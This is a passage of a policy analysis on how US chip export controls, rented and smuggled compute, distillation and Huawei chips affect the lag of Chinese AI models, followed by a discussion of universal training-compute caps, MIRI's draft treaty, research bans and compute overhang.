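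In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models of similar ability on cyber tasks, the only kind it measured. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It narrowed on these tasks even though it widened slightly on Epoch AI's general measure.

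Kimi K3 looked weaker on harder tests in the same field. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises an assessment of K3 that AISI and its American counterpart published on 23 July 2026. On 41 vulnerabilities in a web browser's code engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't see that difference.

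The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, on purpose or by accident. The comparison may be a little unfair to open models, because private testers often run them through outside hosting companies whose versions perform worse. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the gap on Epoch AI's index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1. Together, the measurements suggest a lag of at least four months and perhaps as much as a year.

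### Similar scores from much less training compute

The most impressive evidence for efficiency is in the training compute behind these scores. Epoch AI's table gives both for a number of models:

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
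| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of its score with less than a hundredth of the compute. But Grok 4 is a poor basis for comparison, because GPT-5 beat it only a month after Grok 4's release with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower with about an eleventh of the compute. If methods become three to six times as efficient each year, half a year of ordinary progress explains a factor of about two in that difference. The remaining factor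 of about five could come from better methods, distillation, training data that resemble the tests, or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute.

Two models in the table allow a comparison at nearly equal compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and took almost the same number of operations to train, and the Chinese model scored 5 points higher. This is what one would expect if American developers with plenty of chips had neglected efficiency. However, this is only one pair, the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI's best work went into GPT-5 rather than gpt-oss, which it released for free.

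All these figures exclude research compute and the compute used for any other model whose answers went into the training data. A developer can therefore appear to use very little compute in this table and still depend on a lot of hardware, some of it American.

### Where the compute came from

The restrictions were much looser in practice than on paper. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every supply it could identify. It counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100:

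| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models would need and got nearly the same figure, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives somewhat different shares, with remote access supplying nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a fifth, according to the Hindustan Times analysis. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 higher than ChinaTalk does, at 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000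 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's compute, not counting compute rented abroad.

By the first two estimates, about half of China's compute came through channels that the controls didn't cover or failed to stop. In the year before the October 2023 rules, Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s, the very capable chip on which DeepSeek trained V3. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly stockpiled a lot of advanced Nvidia hardware, so blocking a sale today may not affect their training for some time.

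Developers seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of delays in sending data between countries, but a run takes place inside one data centre, and its operators can work from anywhere. A Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, published in the Hindustan Times, states that many Chinese laboratories trained their models in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

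How long a lag should a shortage of this size cause? ChinaTalk compares its total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which leaves the rest of the world with about six times as much as China. If compute grows fivefold a year on both sides and everyone's methods improve threefold, a developer with a sixth of its rival's compute is

ln 6 / ln 15 ≈ 0.66 years

behind, or about eight months. Without the rented and smuggled chips the ratio would have been nearly 14 to 1, and the lag would have been almost a year.

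Eight months is longer than the lag on most public tests and about the same as the lag after correcting for private ones. So one can explain why Chinese developers are so close without assuming that scarcity made them unusually inventive, although the calculation can't rule that out. It assumes that a country's stock of chips determines the size of its best training run, and it ignores how each side divides its chips among laboratories, experiments and customers.

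### Where the shortage showed

Chinese developers short of chips have mostly cut service to customers and experiments before cutting their flagship training runs. According to Mint's 2025 report *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, the restrictions caused the most problems after training. Moonshot admitted that its newly released Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. The article also links the shortage to the Chinese habit of publishing model parameters, which lets hosting companies elsewhere use their own chips to serve customers the developer can't.

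The pattern continued in 2026, when Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July. In mid-November DeepSeek began to limit the length of documents its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the company told the Wall Street Journal that it was moving chips to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. They gave no figures, but critics of the controls cite their companies as proof that scarcity helps.

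The shortage also seems to have influenced what Chinese developers work on. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China concentrates on efficient models partly because of limited access to large-scale compute and capital, and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tight controls, concluded in 2026 that the constraints hadn't stopped Chinese progress in models but had "shaped" it. This change of direction is more plausible than a gain in overall efficiency, since a company can put more of its engineers onto saving compute without finding more improvements in total than it would have with plenty of chips.

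### Answers from American models

Distillation is the hardest of these supplies to count. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation. It blamed several Chinese developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026. OpenAI has also accused people connected with Moonshot of distillation. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders can't check the attributions.

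If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would produce 0.2 trillion tokens. That's about 0.6% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, so distillation on this scale couldn't replace the main phase of training. But it could supply a large part of the much smaller set of worked answers that developers use afterwards to teach a model reasoning, coding and tool use, which are the skills most of the tests measure.

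The measured lag is therefore a poor guide to what efficiency alone can do. Distillation also makes the follower depend on the leader, since a developer can't copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven cyber results, though Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

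### Chips made in China

A developer that can't buy foreign chips may also turn to domestic ones, which reduces the pressure to make its algorithms more efficient. China's main supplier is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Its best current chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100 from 2022, so that output equals about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. David Feith, who argued for strong controls in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei makes 1 to 2% as much computing power as the United States.

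Both comparisons are with American production. An additional 880,000 is large relative to China's own stock of about 2.8 million, but the rest of the world is adding compute much faster. If China gained only Huawei's output in 2026 and everyone else gained Nvidia's, the sixfold gap would grow to about elevenfold, and the lag formula would give a lag of ten or eleven months instead of eight.

American controls on chipmaking equipment account for much of Huawei's difficulty. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its processors, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to, and Epoch AI expects the gap to stay about twofold until 2030. Memory is currently an even tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun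 producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei's engineers have designed around these shortages. They shrank the two processor dies in each chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. They made one version of the Ascend 950 with ordinary, slower memory for the stage of answering a question that needs memory speed least. They also link 384 chips into a single fast system, where Nvidia's comparable product links 72. These changes are better evidence for induced innovation than anything in the record of Chinese training methods, because each saves an input that the controls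 made scarce. Like the cotton gins of the 1860s, the new designs make poorer material usable but haven't made up for the loss. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Domestic companies' share of China's AI chip supply is a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers will have. UBS, a bank, expects that share to reach nearly 90% in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, but it would rise even without growth in Chinese production if foreign chips stopped arriving.

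It is still uncertain whether Huawei's Ascend chips can train a frontier model. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed. In November 2026, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek was training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the run uses Huawei's hardware. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said publicly that the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself.

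### First signs after the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule is a sharper test than the earlier steps, because it threatens something like a quarter of China's supply at once and some developers depend on that supply more than others. Most of what is known about its effects comes from the Reuters report in The Business Times and from statements that companies made to investors:

| Report | Who made it | What kind of evidence it is |
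|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and hadn't done so | Two unnamed people | Anonymous report of an event |
| GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later | One of them | Anonymous forecast |
| Moonshot's major releases could be 12 months apart or more, instead of six | An unnamed person who knows its operations | Anonymous forecast, if it loses all overseas compute |
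| Tencent will train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates | Its president, Martin Lau | Forecast on the record |
| Alibaba's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years | Its chief executive, Eddie Wu | Forecast on the record |
| GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion | Z.ai | Company claim |
| Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture | Moonshot, in July 2026 | Company claim, from before the rule |

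Only the missed date for GLM-5.5 has already happened, and the rule can't have had much to do with it. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to American companies getting better at blocking distillation. Tencent and Alibaba have commercial reasons to prepare investors for bad news, but a company president's prediction of slower training is stronger evidence than an unnamed source's claim, because he will have to answer for it.

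Timing also weakens the evidence on the other side. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect, so the model's new design can't be a response to the rule. Its total parameter count doesn't show how much compute the company saved, since only active parameters matter for that. Kimi K3 is very large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot had more than architecture to work with.

Z.ai's plans are more informative than its claim that a model with 750 billion parameters could do the work of one with three trillion. When it announced this, it was also preparing GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters. It evidently wanted both the better design and more scale. That fits the argument that efficiency makes extra chips more valuable to a leading developer, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency lets such a developer do without them.

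Some Chinese developers are more exposed to the controls than others. The consultant Paul Triolo says in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (VOA, December 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips overseas, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Moonshot had been releasing a major model every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, but the person who spoke to Reuters now expects K4 around the middle of 2027. Small laboratories are also more vulnerable than Alibaba or Tencent because they have no other business to fund them through a long gap between models.

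### What to expect in 2027

If hardware is the main constraint, the Chinese lag should clearly grow during 2027. If China lost all its rented compute and gained only Huawei's 2026 output, the rest of the world would have about 15 times as much compute as China, and the lag formula would give a year, up from eight months. The formula is too crude to take the one-year figure literally. Chinese releases should also become less frequent, especially at Moonshot. Kyle Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term.

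All of this is compatible with the claim that efficiency improves anyway. If that claim is right, Chinese developers will keep getting more out of each operation, at about the same rate as before and as everyone else. A Chinese model in late 2027 that beats today's best American model wouldn't be evidence against the controls, because American models will have improved too.

If efficiency can substitute for hardware, the lag should stay near four months on Epoch AI's index, and not grow on private tests, even as Chinese training runs fall further behind American ones in size. Chinese developers would also have to achieve this without training on American models' answers. That second condition may be hard to verify, since according to Reuters' source Moonshot has already begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

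If scarcity itself produces extra efficiency, the developers that lose the most compute should improve their methods fastest. Moonshot's gains per operation would then accelerate after February 2027, relative to both its own record and the records of DeepSeek and the American laboratories. No other view predicts that difference. A good Kimi K4 wouldn't be enough to show this acceleration, because Moonshot was already improving quickly while it still had its rented chips.

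If DeepSeek's V5 comes close to the frontier after training on Ascend chips, it will show that China can replace some foreign hardware with its own, which would be a serious problem for the controls. It will support the argument that scarcity pushes developers toward efficiency only if DeepSeek also reports that the training run was small. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

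Several things could still spoil the test. BIS will judge licence applications case by case and could let much of the renting continue. Beijing could let in H200s, many of which are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. American companies are tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, so a longer lag wouldn't by itself show which measure had worked. And because a large training run takes months, most models released before mid-2027 will have been trained at least partly on compute obtained under the old rules.

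## Limits that apply to every developer

Export controls leave developers outside China free to build larger models, which Chinese developers can then learn from. A limit on every developer would leave no unrestricted developers to copy from, but rivals would have to agree to it.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest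 Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations in a training run, but better methods let developers achieve more with the same number. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because they fear a particular capability. With today's methods, that capability would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the cap and about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. By the delay formula, ln 500 / ln a, developers reach the capability without breaking the cap after 5.7 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 3.5 years at sixfold, and 1.5 years at sixtyfold.

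*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, doesn't specify which rate in its 3- to 60-fold range would hold under a cap. The highest rates probably wouldn't hold, because they measure catch-up progress, which partly depends on distillation. Under a universal cap, developers would have no new and better models to distil. They could still distil the models that existed when the cap began, so the compute needed to match those models might keep falling quickly.

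A capability that no model has yet would have to come from better methods. The evidence supports efficiency gains from better methods of about threefold a year, and sixfold is quite possible. Progress could also be slower, because some past gains depended on growing compute. If efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured on small budgets, the cap in the example would last almost 14 years.

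A rule can also make distillation count against the cap. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes a looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, under which a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model. A developer that distilled Grok 4 would therefore have used about half its allowance before training the new model.

Better methods also mean that inspectors have to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. With today's methods, the same chips would need a thousand years to reach the capability in the example. If methods improved threefold each year, then after 5.7 years the chips would need only two years, and after 7.7 years they would need less than three months.

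Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace. If they divided it by three each year, it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² operations in about a week, so inspectors would then have to find very small groups of chips anywhere in the world. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

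### The proposal to restrict efficiency research

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would have to restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, because capabilities could still rise through better algorithms if only compute were limited. They are concerned about the steady yearly gain in efficiency, but also that a single invention on the scale of the Transformer could arrive with little warning, or that some approach other than deep learning might need far less compute.

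Their draft combines limits on training, chips and research. The main numerical limits are:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted in size |
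| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. The agreement would let people keep running those models and would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, which is about 1% of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro and enough for ordinary fine-tuning. Developers would therefore start from the best existing models, which are much more capable than anything 10²⁴ FLOP can produce from scratch.

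The research clauses cover methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute needed to train it. They also cover spreading a training run over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. A technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may fund, publish, teach or host. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Governments could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

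The list of approved methods gives inspectors another check, because a technique that isn't on it suggests somebody has done forbidden research. It also applies to experiments that the main cap would miss, since none of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP to develop.

*The Closing Window* uses this draft as its model and examines what would make such a regime infeasible. Barnett rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Unlike a chip, which a government can seize, a method can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have read it.

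He concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Whether he is right depends on how far the cap is below the compute a dangerous model needs. With the 500-fold margin in the example, a cap could last for years without a research ban. If the margin were twofold, the cap would last about seven and a half months at threefold yearly progress and two months at sixtyfold. Nobody knows the margin, because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Barnett's case for acting early rests largely on this uncertainty.

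He also argues that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. A model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the parameters of the best open models fit in about a terabyte. No country could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

### Objections to a research ban

Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They discuss most of the obvious objections, though they chose which ones to answer. Some of their replies are better than others.

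On enforcement, they point out that few people do this work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, based on the 2,708 contributors credited across six recent models, and that perhaps a few hundred of those researchers are critical. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of that many people, but the leading conferences draw about 70,000, and tens of millions may know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections. It would also be hard to separate restricted research from permitted research, since a way to train a medical model with less compute may work just as well on a general one.

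AI agents make enforcement even harder. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't clearly seem able to speed up AI research enough to matter. AI labs have since reported that agents do a good deal of their research. An agreement signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking for new training runs.

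The ban would also limit scientific freedom, because it covers teaching and publishing as well as experiments. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that held back private work on cryptography until 1996, although the attempt to restrict RSA encryption failed. They accept that these precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures work.

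Their main reply is that the alternative would be more intrusive. If efficiency kept improving, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor them or give up. They answer the related worry that tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that uncontrolled superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of one to ten people.

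They list the lost benefits of more capable AI among the agreement's drawbacks, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead. Continued use of existing models would reduce the loss, as would exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, under which the technical body could even allow runs above the cap. They consider the remaining loss justified because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Anyone who thinks the risk is much smaller could reasonably disagree.

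Secret government programmes may be the most serious problem. A universal cap makes cheating more valuable, because a country that secretly broke it would have no competitors at the frontier. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors. But each inspection needs consensus in an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this. Barnett notes that a country may refuse access to military data centres even when it has nothing to hide, so its rivals can't tell whether it is cheating. He takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles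 and warheads, which are much harder to hide than a research project with a few people.

### What happens when the limit ends

A limit may only postpone progress that then arrives all at once. The unused capacity that allows such a jump is called a compute overhang, and it can build up in both hardware and methods. Factories may keep making chips that nobody is allowed to use for a large training run, and researchers may keep finding methods that they can't yet apply at full scale, including some that help only in runs larger than the limit allows.

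AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, capability jumps to where it would have been without the pause, so the pause delays progress only while it lasts. In the other, progress resumes at its old pace, so everything after a three-year pause arrives three years late. According to the essay, the truth probably lies somewhere in between.

The outcome depends on what keeps growing during the limit. Suppose it lasts three years, the stock of AI chips would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, and methods improve threefold a year:

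| What the limit stops | Growth in effective compute during the three years | Further jump available at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 422-fold | None |
| Growth in the size of training runs | 27-fold | 16-fold |
| All new large models, but not small experiments or chip production | None | Up to 422-fold |
| Growth in training runs, and efficiency research | None | 16-fold |
| Growth in the stock of chips | 27-fold | None at once |

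The last row shows why a cap on chip production leaves less overhang than a pause in training while chips accumulate. Stored chips can join a training run as soon as the limit ends, but chips that were never made still have to be manufactured and then need a building and electricity. If production resumed at a rate that raised the stock 2.5-fold in the first year, developers would end that year with 2.5 times today's chips, compared with 39 times today's if chips had accumulated throughout. Idle factories are also stored capacity, but it takes much longer to put to use.

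For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets the executive council cap yearly chip production. It doesn't require a cap, because people need chips to use existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that a country leaving the agreement might therefore build a dangerous model quickly. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the current uses of AI.

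Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out an intermediate case. The model follows a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months and whose research speeds up with the square root of its compute. After a 12-month pause, the laboratory has four times the compute and does research twice as fast as when it stopped. If a milestone would have arrived at month t₀ without a pause, it arrives at month t₁, where

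e^(γt₁) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γz) × (e^(γd) − 1).

Here z is the month in which the pause starts, d is its length, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, about 0.058. With a 12-month pause at the start, the first milestone afterwards comes 12 months late, but one due in month 18 comes in month 23, only five months late. If compute didn't grow during or after the pause, every milestone would be 12 months late. Which of the two simple models is closer to the truth therefore depends largely on the growth of compute.

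In this model, catching up quickly isn't necessarily more dangerous. Even if safety research achieves nothing, an early 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory later spends less time with highly capable but unsafe models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. They also depend on the assumption that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens fast. People who worry about overhang doubt that assumption, and Gan accepts that faster catch-up could add risk if it is wrong.

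Stored hardware may be less useful than it appears in the table, because developers learn from each generation of models. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done a run of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. A laboratory that has spent three years under a cap would lack that experience.

Some people fear that a cap would push researchers to find fundamentally more efficient methods, so that AI ended up more capable after the limit than if compute had grown freely. That would happen only if scarcity caused extra efficiency, which the Chinese record doesn't establish, and if the new methods also worked in very large runs.

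Historical examples provide little evidence here. The LessWrong post *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports that overhang is uncommon. One commenter suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example, because it limited warships until 1936 and the United States then built an enormous fleet. The post's author looked into it but found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without an earlier treaty.

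### Whether training compute measures the danger

A cap on training compute also has to cover the models that pose the danger. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is an early criticism of the assumption that it would. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy wrongly measures an AI system's danger by how much compute went into it. Ukraine's military uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small computers. A dataset of Chinese origin is used to train software to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No threshold for frontier models would affect either system.

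Thresholds can also catch large models that pose little danger. Gupta and Reddie add that once a measure becomes a target, companies find ways to satisfy it without reducing the risk. Reasoning models are a possible example, since a training cap doesn't count the extra operations they use when they run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as an early sign that training compute may matter less in future. Aguirre's proposal addresses this by also capping a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

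The military examples are a stronger argument against using thresholds to control weapons than against using them to prevent superintelligence. A program that recognises ships won't develop into a general-purpose system that outperforms people at everything. The more relevant problem for a universal cap is that general-purpose models vary widely in efficiency, as Mertens and colleagues found even within a single company. A cap strict enough to stop the most efficient dangerous model would also stop many harmless ones.

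Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as a first filter, followed by other tests. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they need a rule that works before training, so they limit operations, which are easy to define and count in advance.

This defence works better for a reporting rule than for a ban. If a reporting threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the model, and dozens of models above that line were already in use when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They say the limit needs to be that low to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. Gupta and Reddie would instead test systems for specific dangerous abilities and keep updating the tests, taking account of data and algorithms as well as compute. Those tests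 would catch small military systems that a compute threshold misses, but a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it.
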